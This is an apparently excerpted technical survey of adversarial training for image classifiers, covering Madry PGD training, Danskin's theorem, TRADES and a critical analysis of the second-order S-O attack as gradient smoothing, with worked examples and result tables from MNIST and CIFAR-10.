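Ensemble adversarial training and ATDA kept the one-step attack and changed other parts of training. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues concluded that robust training needs a large enough network and the strongest attack available, for which they chose PGD, a multi-step attack. TRADES, published in 2019, also trains on multi-step attacks but changes the loss so that the trainer can decide how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness.

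### The Madry training loop

For each batch of labelled images, the trainer does the following:

1. Move every image to a random point within the perturbation budget.
2. Run PGD from there on the current network, raising the loss for the true label.
3. Hold the attacked images fixed, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
4. Update the weights with that gradient, discard the attacked images, and go on to the next batch.

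Mądry and colleagues computed the loss only on attacked images, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had also included clean ones. Each update takes eight gradient computations on CIFAR-10 and 41 on MNIST, compared with one in ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD only once per image in each pass through the data, because the image gets a new random start in the next pass anyway.

### Danskin's theorem and its limits

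The third step holds the perturbation fixed, although the worst perturbation shifts whenever the weights change. The trainer wants to lower the worst-case loss φ(θ), which is the inner maximum of the min-max problem for one image, and it isn't obvious that the gradient at one fixed δ will do this. Mądry and colleagues justified it with Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s. Suppose that S is closed and bounded, and that the gradient of the loss with respect to θ exists and varies continuously with θ and δ. Then the slope of φ in any direction h is

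φ′(θ; h) = max over δ* of hᵀ ∇L(θ, x + δ*, y)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights and δ* ranges over all the perturbations that reach the maximum. If only one perturbation reaches it, then ∇φ(θ) = ∇L(θ, x + δ*, y). In that case the trainer can treat the worst-case image like any other training image, because a small shift in the maximiser has no first-order effect on the maximum.

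Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that neither assumption quite holds for a neural network. ReLU units and max-pooling units, which pass on the largest of several values, put kinks in the loss. The researchers argued that this hardly matters, since the kinks take up no volume and training will practically never land on one. The bigger problem is that PGD finds only a local maximum. To address this, they considered a smaller region S′ in which that local maximum is the highest point. The update then lowers the worst-case loss within S′, so the network improves against that adversarial example, though the argument doesn't guarantee any improvement across the rest of S.

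How much this costs depends on how poor the local maximum is. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a substantially suboptimal attack can make the weight update misleading, and one-step training at large budgets is an extreme example. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves, under further assumptions, that training converges with approximate maximisers. It measures their quality by how much further the loss could rise within the budget if it kept its current slope:

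c(x′) = max over permitted x of (x − x′)ᵀ g(x′)

where x′ is the image that the attack returned and g(x′) the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels there. This is zero if no permitted move would raise the loss to first order. A low local peak also passes this test, so a good value does not rule out a higher peak elsewhere.

Mądry and colleagues had derived from the theorem that a step against the gradient at any exact maximiser lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can fail when several maximisers tie, even if the network is smooth and the attack finds an exact maximiser. Their co-author Volkan Cevher gives an example in the slides for a talk, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Let the network have a single weight w, let δ lie between −1 and 1,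 and let the loss be wδ. The worst-case loss is then |w|. At w = 0.5 the only maximiser is δ = 1, the gradient with respect to w is 1, and a step of 0.1 lowers the worst-case loss to 0.4. At w = 0 every δ gives the same loss. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is again 1, and the same step moves w to −0.1, raising the worst-case loss from 0 to 0.1. A smaller step would also raise it.

The original proof showed only that φ rises in the direction of the gradient. A smooth function would then fall in the opposite direction, but φ is a maximum over many perturbations, so it can have a kink where several of them tie, and rise both ways, as |w| does at zero. Cevher argues that ties are the usual case, because PGD runs from different starting points end far apart with nearly the same loss. Strictly speaking, these are near ties, so the gradient at the highest peak is correct only for a step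 short enough that no other peak overtakes it.

Latorre and colleagues proposed a replacement update based on a correct reading of the theorem. On CIFAR-10, it raised robustness faster early on and made training more stable. PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the values passing through it, and Latorre and colleagues concede that current theory cannot explain why. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) treated training as a game in which attacker and trainer take turns making their best reply. They proved that the game may never settle, even for a linear classifier, although it has a unique equilibrium, which is robust.

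The case for Madry adversarial training therefore rests on experiments. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily for both datasets. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also notes that the theorem does not strictly apply, but that the method seems to work well in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

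### PGD as a universal first-order adversary

If PGD often stopped at poor local maxima, then training on its examples would leave better ones untouched. Mądry and colleagues examined this by running PGD many times on the same image from random points in the l-infinity region. They compared ordinary networks with PGD-trained ones and found the following:

- The loss rose in a fairly consistent way from every start and soon levelled off.
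- The final losses clustered tightly. For five test images from each dataset they repeated the attack from 100,000 starting points, and no run ended with a loss far above the rest.
- The final losses were much lower on the PGD-trained networks.
- The end points were far apart. Their l2 distances were close to those between two random points in the region, which on MNIST works out at about 6.9, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees.
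- On the straight line between two of these maxima the loss dipped in the middle, but it stayed well above the loss at a random point.
- Some successful perturbations pointed against the gradient at the clean image, so an attack that followed that gradient alone would have missed them.

The loss around each image seems to have many separate local maxima with similar values. It therefore hardly matters which one PGD reaches, and a single run per image should be enough for training.

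From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attack which uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input "will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD". They called PGD a universal first-order adversary because, if the conjecture holds, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every first-order attack. They compared this to modern cryptography, which protects only against attackers with limited computing time. They considered first-order attackers a broad enough class to cover all the approaches then in use, since researchers solve most optimisation problems in machine learning with first-order methods.

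The conjecture allows for isolated peaks much higher than the rest, as Madry et al. acknowledged. Random restarts are a weak test for these. A peak's basin is the set of starting points from which PGD climbs to it. If the basin fills one part in 100,000 of the region, 100,000 random starts will all miss it with about 37% probability. In high dimensions, a basin can fill a much smaller fraction than that and still be wide in every direction. For example, a cube half as wide as the MNIST region in each of its 784 dimensions fills about one part in 10²³⁶ of it.

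The restart experiments did not test attackers who use information other than gradients, such as curvature or predicted labels alone. Mądry and colleagues expected attackers without access to the gradients to do worse, but this holds only if the gradients are informative. The experiments also covered only the l-infinity region and two kinds of training. A defence that makes the loss surface spiky could behave differently.

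An attack can also find the highest cross-entropy in the allowed region and still leave the image correctly classified, as Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. Their example can be put into numbers for ten classes. At point A the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09, and the remaining eight 0.10 each. The correct class still has the highest probability, and the loss is −ln 0.11 = 2.21. At point B the correct class has 0.49 and one wrong class has 0.51, so the network misclassifies the image, but the loss is only −ln 0.49 = 0.71. Maximising cross-entropy therefore selects A over B, and the attack is recorded as a failure even though B is misclassified.

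Robey and colleagues instead maximise the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one, separately for each wrong class, and keep the largest result. If the maximum is positive, the image that reaches it is adversarial; otherwise, no adversarial example exists within the budget. This removes the mismatch between what the attack maximises and what the attacker wants, but the attack must still find the maximum by searching with gradients.

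### The l-infinity results of 2017

The table gives the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported for their PGD-trained MNIST network and their wide CIFAR-10 network. The transferred attacks came from a second network they trained the same way from different initial weights.

| Attack | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, fewer steps | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
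| PGD, more steps | 91.8% (100 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | not reported |
| PGD on the difference between class scores | 94.0% (40 steps) | 46.8% (30 steps) |
| Transferred PGD | 96.0% (40 steps) | 64.2% (7 steps) |

An MNIST network of the same design with ordinary training reached 99.2% accuracy on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM. FGSM-trained networks had scored zero against PGD on both datasets, so these were very large gains. The attacks also rank in the order expected if the gradients are informative. PGD does more damage than FGSM, extra steps add a little more, and attacks made on another network do less. The attack on the difference between class scores avoids the problem that Robey and colleagues later described, and was slightly weaker than PGD on cross-entropy, so the choice of loss made little difference to these attacks.

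On MNIST, going from one start to 20 lowered accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack from 93.2% to 90.4%. About 280 of the 10,000 test images were therefore classified correctly after one run but misclassified after at least one of the 20. This is compatible with tightly clustered losses, because a small difference in loss can change the predicted label of an image near the boundary between two classes. Because restarts can change the result this much, a figure for robust accuracy under PGD is incomplete without the number of steps and restarts.

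Accuracy on CIFAR-10 declined gradually as the attacker's budget rose above the one used in training, while accuracy on MNIST fell sharply just above 0.3. The MNIST network also seemed robust to large l2 changes, which a later revision of the paper attributed to threshold filters in the network's first layer that may make PGD less effective. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory", published their code and networks, and invited others to attack them.

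### Network capacity

Mądry and colleagues expected robust training to need larger networks, because a boundary that separates whole cubes around the images can be much more complicated than one that separates only the images themselves. On MNIST they began with a network that had only 2 and 4 filters in its two convolutional layers, and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks learned the digits when trained on clean images, but under PGD training they predicted the same class for every image. Larger networks did not do this, and their loss on attacked images fell as their size increased.

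On CIFAR-10, Madry et al. compared a standard ResNet with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. The training loss is the average cross-entropy on the PGD-attacked training images.

| PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| Ten times as wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

The extra width raised clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points but accuracy under PGD by only 2.1. The training losses help to explain why. The narrower network's cross-entropy of 1.11 corresponds to a typical probability of about 33% for the correct class, and the wide network's 0.0218 to about 98%. Measured by PGD, the wide network had therefore almost solved the min-max problem on its training images, but it still misclassified more than half of the attacked test images. By then the obstacle on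 CIFAR-10 was generalisation to new images more than capacity or optimisation. Later researchers named this robust overfitting. Robey and colleagues attribute it to attacks that maximise cross-entropy, since it did not appear when they trained with their own attack.

Width alone gave almost no protection. Making an ordinarily trained network's layers ten times as wide raised its accuracy under the same PGD attack from 0.8% to 3.5%.

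### Natural error and boundary error

A Madry-trained network can fail on an attacked image either because it already misclassified the clean image or because the attack pushed a correctly classified image across the decision boundary. The Madry loss does not distinguish these cases. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) based TRADES on this distinction in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*.

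They worked with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and a network that outputs a score f(x), whose sign is the prediction. The natural error is the probability that the network misclassifies a clean image, so that f(x)y ≤ 0. The boundary error is the probability that it classifies the clean image correctly but some x′ within the budget lies on or across the decision boundary, so that f(x′)f(x) ≤ 0. An image can't fall into both groups, and every robust error belongs to one of them, so

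robust error = natural error + boundary error

The wide CIFAR-10 network of Madry and colleagues had a natural error of 12.7% and a robust error of at least 54.2%, so its boundary error was at least 41.5%.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and labels that alternate in strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips exactly has a natural error of 0, but its boundary error is 100% because every point lies within ε of a strip with the other label. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50% and a boundary error of 0, so its robust error is lower. The example is rather artificial, because the attacker's budget is large enough to change the true label. It proves that a trade-off can exist, but not that one must exist for photographs of cats and trucks at a budget of 8/255.

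### From error to loss

Neither error can be used directly in training, because both count mistakes and a count has no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues bounded each from above with a surrogate, a smooth function φ that is at least 1 wherever its argument is negative and at least 0 elsewhere. The logistic loss, log₂(1 + e^(−a)), is an example.

For the natural error the surrogate is φ(f(x)y), as in ordinary training. The bound on the boundary error takes three steps:

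1. Drop the condition that the network classifies the clean image correctly. This can only increase the probability.
2. What remains is the probability that some permitted x′ gets a different sign from x, so that f(x)f(x′)/λ is negative. Here λ is any positive number, and dividing by it does not change the sign.
3. Replace the count with φ, which gives the average of max φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) over all images.

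The full theorem limits how far the robust error can exceed the lowest possible natural error. Zhang and colleagues also proved that no tighter bound of this kind holds for every data distribution. To test the bound in practice, they trained a network to tell ones from threes on MNIST with a budget of 0.1, and found the two sides of the inequality about 0.006 apart. They present this gap as evidence that the bound is tight, but the robust error was also only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the quantity it bounds.

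For more than two classes they moved the weight outside the surrogate and used a loss for comparing lists of probabilities. With p(x) for the network's class probabilities, the TRADES loss is

−ln p_y(x) + β · max over x′ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image, where p_y is the probability of the correct class. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q), which is zero if the two predictions agree and grows as they differ more. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, controls how heavily boundary error is penalized. They call this extension to more than two classes a heuristic, and the theorem covers only two classes.

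For example, a network with three classes, the first of which is correct, might give the clean image the probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the attacked image (0.5, 0.4, 0.1).

- The clean term is −ln 0.8 = 0.22.
- The divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) = 0.376 − 0.139 + 0 = 0.24.
- The TRADES loss is 0.46 for β = 1 and 1.65 for β = 6.
- The Madry loss on the same attacked image would be −ln 0.5 = 0.69, whatever the network predicted for the clean one.

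With β = 6, most of the loss comes from the change in the prediction, even though both predictions are correct.

### How the TRADES attack differs

Madry training searches for a perturbed image that maximizes the loss on the true label. TRADES searches for one whose prediction is furthest from the network's prediction on the clean image. This search doesn't use the label, so the second term of the TRADES loss, which penalizes the difference between the two predictions, also works on unlabelled images.

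PGD cannot start at the clean image, because the divergence there is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and PGD would not move. Zhang and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each pixel before the first step, while Madry training starts at a random point in the permitted region. The condition that Li and colleagues assumed for their second-order attack does hold at the clean image, because the gradient is zero and the Hessian H generally is not. After a small shift δ, the gradient is approximately Hδ, so the first steps of this first-order attack depend on curvature.

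*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) notes the objection that TRADES, whose penalty does not use the label, pulls the clean and attacked predictions together even when the clean one is wrong. Suppose the network gives a clean image the probabilities (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), again with the first class correct. An attacked version with (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) has a divergence of 0.05, and one with (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) has a divergence of 0.21. The attack maximises the divergence, so it selects the second version, which the network classifies correctly, and the penalty then pushes that prediction back towards the wrong class. This follows from the first step of the bound, which drops the condition that the clean image is classified correctly. A later method called MART treats misclassified images separately for this reason. *THAT* (2021) notes a different problem, that in datasets with many classes, labels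 with probabilities near zero can dominate the divergence.

### The original TRADES results

Zhang and colleagues first varied β. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031 and a small network on MNIST with a budget of 0.1. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD with 20 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST.

| β | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% / 26.5% | 99.4% / 91.1% |
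| 1 | 87.0% / 44.7% | 99.3% / 94.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% / 50.6% | 99.2% / 95.7% |

On CIFAR-10, raising the TRADES parameter β from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under attack by 18 percentage points and lowered accuracy on clean images by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 added 6 more points under attack and lowered clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, improving robustness barely reduced clean accuracy.

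The comparison with Madry training used larger networks and perturbation budgets of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST. The shorter PGD attack again ran for 20 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD, 20 or 40 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Madry | 87.30% | 47.04% | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% | 48.90% |
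| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 56.43% |
| MNIST | Madry | 99.36% | 96.01% | not reported |
| MNIST | TRADES, β = 6 | 99.48% | 96.07% | 95.60% |

In 2019, TRADES was a clear advance over Madry training on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under attack was nearly ten percentage points higher, and its accuracy on clean images was 2.4 points lower. On MNIST, it correctly classified six more images in 10,000 under attack. Running PGD for 1,000 steps was barely more effective than running it for 20, so the attack had nearly stopped making progress. Later evaluations found lower CIFAR-10 scores and showed that TRADES training was unstable in some settings.

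Penalising changes in a classifier's predictions adds little robustness unless an attack is used to find those changes. Like TRADES, the earlier method of stability training penalises differences between two predictions, but it compares the clean image with a randomly noisy copy instead of an attacked one. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, stability training reached 94.64% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.15% under PGD.

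Weaker attacks gave misleading results for the same TRADES networks. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, with the same stated budget, the network with β = 6 scored 81.24%, almost 25 points more than under PGD. The network with β = 1 scored 84.03% and so appeared more robust, the reverse of the order under PGD. A weak attack mostly measures clean accuracy, so the less robust of two networks can score higher.

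TRADES outperformed Madry training against transferred attacks, as it had against PGD. On CIFAR-10, the TRADES network kept 70.14% accuracy on adversarial images made on a Madry-trained network, which kept 66.00% on images made on the TRADES network. The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge provided an independent test on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Defences returned only a predicted label, and the organisers tested them with the five best attacks submitted by other entrants. Each defence's score was the average l2 size of the smallest change that fooled it. An entry based on TRADES came first among about 2,000 submissions, with a score 11.41% higher than the runner-up's.

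## The second-order attack of 2018

Madry adversarial training and TRADES use PGD both to make their training images and to test the finished network. If PGD searches the permitted region badly, the training images are too weak, and the test is too weak to reveal the problem. In September 2018, Li, Chen, Wang and Carin posted a preprint, *Second-Order Adversarial Attack and Certifiable Robustness*, that introduced an attack meant to exploit the curvature of the loss. They reported that it lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained networks more than existing attacks did. Their 2019 workshop paper, *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, derives the method and calls it the S-O attack.

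### The argument from a flat loss

Li and colleagues began with the degenerate minimum of one-step training. Tramèr and colleagues had suggested multi-step attacks as a cure, but Li and colleagues claimed that multi-step training has the same problem, and argued as follows:

1. The solution of the min-max problem is a saddle point of the loss, where the gradient with respect to the image is zero.
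2. In practice, training makes the loss flat around each clean image, so an attack that follows the gradient explores poorly.
3. If the gradient is zero, the best direction for an l2 attack is the leading eigenvector of the Hessian H, the one with the largest eigenvalue.

As evidence of flatness, Li and colleagues tracked the average l2 length of the gradient while attacking a batch of MNIST images. Under PGD, the gradients were much shorter on a TRADES network than on an ordinarily trained one. On the TRADES network, the S-O attack produced longer gradients than PGD did, which they took as a sign that the S-O attack had found the steepest direction.

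However, a short gradient doesn't by itself slow PGD down, because the standard versions use only the gradient's signs or direction. PGD has trouble when the direction is misleading, or when the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The longer gradients under the S-O attack could also result from the attack's success, since the gradient of the cross-entropy grows as the network's confidence in the correct class falls.

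The PGD formula in the workshop paper uses the raw gradient, without taking its sign or dividing by its length, while the S-O formula does divide by the length. The omission is probably loose notation, because the PGD formula also takes the gradient at the original image in every step. But if the experiments did use raw gradients, the normalised step alone would give the S-O attack a large advantage wherever the loss is flat.

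### One step of power iteration

Li and colleagues avoided computing eigenvectors by using a shortcut from virtual adversarial training, which penalises a classifier for changing its predictions near each training image. The shortcut, which combines two standard methods, first appeared in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015), but Li and colleagues cite the later *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017).

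Power iteration finds a leading eigenvector by repeated multiplication. It starts with a random vector d of length 1 and applies the update

d ← Hd / ‖Hd‖

Each multiplication stretches d most along the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value, so d gradually turns towards that eigenvector unless it starts exactly perpendicular to it.

The finite-difference method then gives Hd without computing H:

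Hd ≈ [ ∇L(x + ξd) − ∇L(x) ] / ξ

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the image and ξ is a small step size. This needs only two ordinary gradients. Li and colleagues assumed that ∇L(x) is zero, dropped it, and stopped after one iteration. The attack direction then becomes

r = g / ‖g‖, with g = ∇L(x + ξd)

This is simply the normalised gradient at a randomly shifted point.

Suppose an image x has two pixels, and the loss at x has zero gradient and a diagonal Hessian H with entries 10 and 1. The direction that raises the loss most is (1, 0). If the random vector is d = (0.6, 0.8), then Hd = (6, 0.8), and dividing by its length of 6.05 gives (0.99, 0.13). Moving 0.1 in this direction raises the loss by about 0.049, compared with 0.021 along d and at most 0.050 in any direction. A second iteration would give (0.9999, 0.013), which would raise the loss only slightly more.

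One iteration can do much worse in 784 dimensions, where a random vector typically has a component of about 1/28 along any given eigenvector. If one eigenvalue is 10 and the other 783 are all 1, the same step typically raises the loss by about 0.010, a fifth of the best gain. But the Hessian formula of Yao and colleagues implies that a ReLU network with ten classes has at most ten nonzero eigenvalues at almost every point. If one eigenvalue is 10, nine are 1 and the rest are zero, a vector d with equal components along the ten eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues gives a gain of 0.046. One iteration is therefore a reasonable choice for these networks if the gradient really is zero.

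### The complete attack

A direction based on a single random vector varies from one draw to the next. To reduce this variance, Li and colleagues averaged the gradient over Gaussian noise. With a finite number n of noisy copies, each step of the attack works as follows:

1. Draw n noise vectors, with standard deviation σ in every pixel, and add each of them to the current image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at each noisy copy, and average the n gradients.
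3. Divide the average by its l2 length, and move the current image by a distance α in that direction.
4. Project the result back into the permitted region.

In symbols, the update is

x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · g(t) / ‖g(t)‖ ], with g(t) = average of ∇L(x(t) + dᵢ)

where dᵢ is the i-th noise vector. The only difference from PGD in l2 is where the attack computes the gradient. The noise doesn't remain in the image, so it uses up none of the perturbation budget. In this respect the S-O attack differs from R+Step-LL and its FGSM version, R+FGSM, whose random step leaves less of the budget for the gradient step, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains.

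The noise can still be large compared with the budget. On MNIST, a noise vector has an l2 length of about 28σ, so σ = 0.1 puts the noisy copies about 2.8 away from the current image, while the l2 budget is 4.0. Each step also requires n gradients instead of one. Forty steps with 20 copies require 800 gradients, as many as 40-step PGD with 20 restarts. The workshop paper doesn't give σ, the number of copies or the number of steps, so readers can't tell whether the two attacks used the same amount of computation.

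### The gradient that the derivation drops

Li and colleagues do not examine how well the complete attack matches its derivation. The problems described here and under the next two headings follow from applying the Taylor expansion to their formulas.

If the gradient at x is not zero, the gradient at the shifted point is approximately

∇L(x + ξd) ≈ ∇L(x) + ξHd

The direction then depends on which term is larger. With the same Hessian and d but a gradient of (0, 0.03) at x, setting ξ = 0.1 gives a sum of (0.6, 0.11), which points along (0.98, 0.18), close to the leading eigenvector. With ξ = 0.000001, the sum is almost exactly (0, 0.03), and the attack follows the ordinary gradient. Dropping ∇L(x) is therefore safe only if the shift is large enough for the curvature term to dominate, but the finite-difference method loses accuracy unless the shift is small.

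Virtual adversarial training doesn't have this problem. Like TRADES, it maximises the divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions. This divergence is smallest at the clean image, so its gradient there is zero. Omitting that gradient from the formula loses nothing, so *Virtual Adversarial Training* could use ξ = 0.000001 in all its experiments. The S-O attack applies the same formula to the classification loss, which generally has a nonzero gradient at the clean image.

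An attack can also compute Hessian products from the difference of two gradients. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, used this difference for one step of power iteration, and used the resulting direction only to choose a starting point for PGD. They tested the attack on a CIFAR-10 network trained with excessive weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For the same number of gradient computations, it was stronger than PGD from a random start. But ordinary PGD also succeeded with more steps, reducing accuracy to 7.11% after 5 steps and to less than 0.1% after 100, so on this network the curvature information mainly saved time. *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning* also computes Hessian products this way.

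### What averaging removes

More seriously, averaging over the noise removes Hd, the term that the derivation was meant to capture. The noise is symmetric, so each vector d is as likely as −d, and the average of Hd is zero. In the two-pixel example with zero gradient, the shifts (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8) give the gradients (6, 0.8) and (−6, −0.8), which cancel.

The full average does have a simple exact meaning. The average of the gradients is the gradient of the average, so

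E[ ∇L(x + d) ] = ∇Lσ(x), where Lσ(x) = E[ L(x + d) ]

Here E is the average over the noise and Lσ is the loss after Gaussian smoothing. With enough noisy copies, the S-O attack is PGD on this smoothed loss. For a smooth loss and small σ, its gradient is approximately

∇Lσ(x) ≈ ∇L(x) + ½σ² ∇ tr(H)

where tr(H) is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The correction depends on how the curvature changes from place to place, which is a matter of third derivatives. If the curvature is the same everywhere, the correction is zero and the averaged gradient equals the ordinary one.

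In practice n is finite, so the noise does not cancel completely. Suppose that the gradient at x is zero and the loss is quadratic. The average of the n gradients is then H times the average noise vector. This noise vector is Gaussian and shorter than a single one by a factor of √n, but normalizing the average gradient removes that factor, so its direction has the same distribution as with a single noisy copy. Using a hundred copies therefore takes a hundred times as much computation without reducing the variance of the direction. Even two power iterations on a single random vector would be a better use of the computation.

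If the gradient at x is small but not zero, more copies make the attack less sensitive to curvature. With 100 copies, the leftover curvature term is typically a tenth as large as with one, while the gradient term stays the same.

### The sign of the curvature

Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which may be negative. If the Hessian in the example had the diagonal entries −10 and 1, the same d would give the direction (−0.99, 0.13), and moving 0.1 along it would lower the loss by 0.049. The best direction would be (0, 1), which would raise the loss by 0.005. Virtual adversarial training avoids this problem as well, because it uses the Hessian at a minimum, where a function has no negative curvature.

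Negative eigenvalues also weaken the saddle-point argument. The min-max solution pairs the trained weights with the worst-case image for those weights, so the gradient in that argument is zero at the worst-case image, not at the clean one. If the worst-case image lies inside the permitted region, the loss has a maximum there, so no direction has positive curvature and following the Hessian from there can't raise the loss to second order. If the image lies on the edge of the region, the gradient need not be zero, because it can point outwards.

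Flatness is easier to justify at the clean image. Cross-entropy can't fall below zero, so a confident correct prediction puts the image close to a minimum, where positive curvature is possible. In a ReLU network, however, the Hessian shrinks along with the gradient as confidence grows. With two classes, both shrink about a hundredfold when the probability of the wrong class falls from 0.01 to 0.0001.

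The Hessian of a ReLU network has no negative eigenvalues, so an isolated peak of the loss inside the permitted region must lie on a kink, where the Hessian does not exist. An averaged gradient can still be useful there.

### The averaged gradient as smoothing

The smoothed loss offers a better explanation of how the attack could succeed where PGD fails. Consider a loss that depends on one pixel value u and rises with small ripples:

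L(u) = u + 0.1 sin(50u)

The slope of the loss is 1 + 5 cos(50u), which varies between −4 and 6. PGD with steps of 0.01 stays near the first peak it reaches, although the loss is higher further on. The second derivative at that peak is about −245, so using the curvature there would not help the attack leave it. Gaussian smoothing with σ = 0.05 shrinks the ripples by a factor of 23. The slope becomes 1 + 0.22 cos(50u), which is positive everywhere, so an attack that follows the averaged gradient keeps climbing.

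Li and colleagues suggest something similar at the end of their derivation, where they say that the random noise helps the attack escape local maxima. This explanation differs from the one based on the leading eigenvector, and it fits the averaged gradient better.

Other researchers had already used the same averaged gradient without reference to the Hessian. Wu, Zhu and colleagues called it the variance-reduced gradient in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, published in February 2018, seven months before the preprint. They used it with sign steps under an l-infinity budget to make adversarial examples that transfer better to other networks. In their account, averaging suppresses small local oscillations of the loss. They noted that others had recently tried similar strategies in white-box attacks. *The Ultimate Combo* (2023), which also studies transfer,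 proves that Gaussian noise smooths the gradients, more so for larger σ.

*Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on defences with rough loss surfaces. Its attack, WT-PGD, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image and then takes an ordinary sign step. WT stands for Weierstrass transform, a mathematical name for Gaussian smoothing. The table gives the accuracy of three of the six defences on CIFAR-10.

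| Defence | PGD, 10 steps | WT-PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | WT-PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winner Takes All | 58.0% | 33.1% | 48.2% | 30.7% |
| Anti-Adversaries | 63.2% | 43.9% | 43.6% | 25.9% |
| Weight-Covariance Alignment | 61.7% | 53.3% | 58.6% | 37.6% |

K-Winner Takes All replaces the ReLU units with a discontinuous function, Anti-Adversaries adds a layer in front of the network that makes the loss discontinuous, and Weight-Covariance Alignment adds random noise inside the network. Against k-Winner Takes All, ten smoothed steps were more effective than a hundred ordinary ones. The comparison isn't quite even, because each smoothed step requires several gradients, but it shows that smoothing can find adversarial examples that PGD misses.

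Eustratiadis and colleagues distinguish smoothing from expectation over transformation, the usual method for attacking randomised defences. Expectation over transformation computes the gradient several times at the same image and averages over the defence's own randomness, so it provides no information about the loss at neighbouring images, and on a deterministic network it gives the ordinary gradient. Smoothing averages over neighbouring images, so it also works on deterministic networks, such as the adversarially trained ones that Li and colleagues attacked. However, smoothing may need many copies. Eustratiadis and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the smoothed loss, and its main term stays the same only if the number of copies grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

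### From the preprint to the NeurIPS paper

The 2018 preprint covered both the attack and a defence. According to its abstract, the attack's success motivated a search for a defence with provable robustness. In 2019 the four researchers presented the attack at a workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference, and the defence at NeurIPS, as *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019). The NeurIPS abstract does not mention the attack. The researchers also turned the preprint into the paper on the defence, and its sixth version, dated 10 November 2019, has the new title. Some later papers, including *Adversarial Boot Camp* (2020), still cite it under the old one.

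The defence adds Gaussian noise to an image many times, classifies every copy, and returns the most frequent class. The shares of the two most frequent classes determine an l2 distance within which no attack can change the result. If those shares are 90% and 10%, the distance is 1.03σ. Cohen and colleagues soon proved a tighter bound, which gives 1.28σ for the same shares. On MNIST with σ = 0.7, the NeurIPS paper reports a guaranteed accuracy of at least 51% against all attacks of l2 length below 1.4, including those that use curvature. The S-O experiments used a larger budget of 4.0.

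*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* also tests the defence against actual attacks, using the technique from the workshop paper. It describes the technique as averaging the gradients of several randomly perturbed copies of the input and does not mention the Hessian. It adds that the result has the same form as averaging over the defence's own noise. The researchers' later description of their method therefore agrees with the smoothing account.

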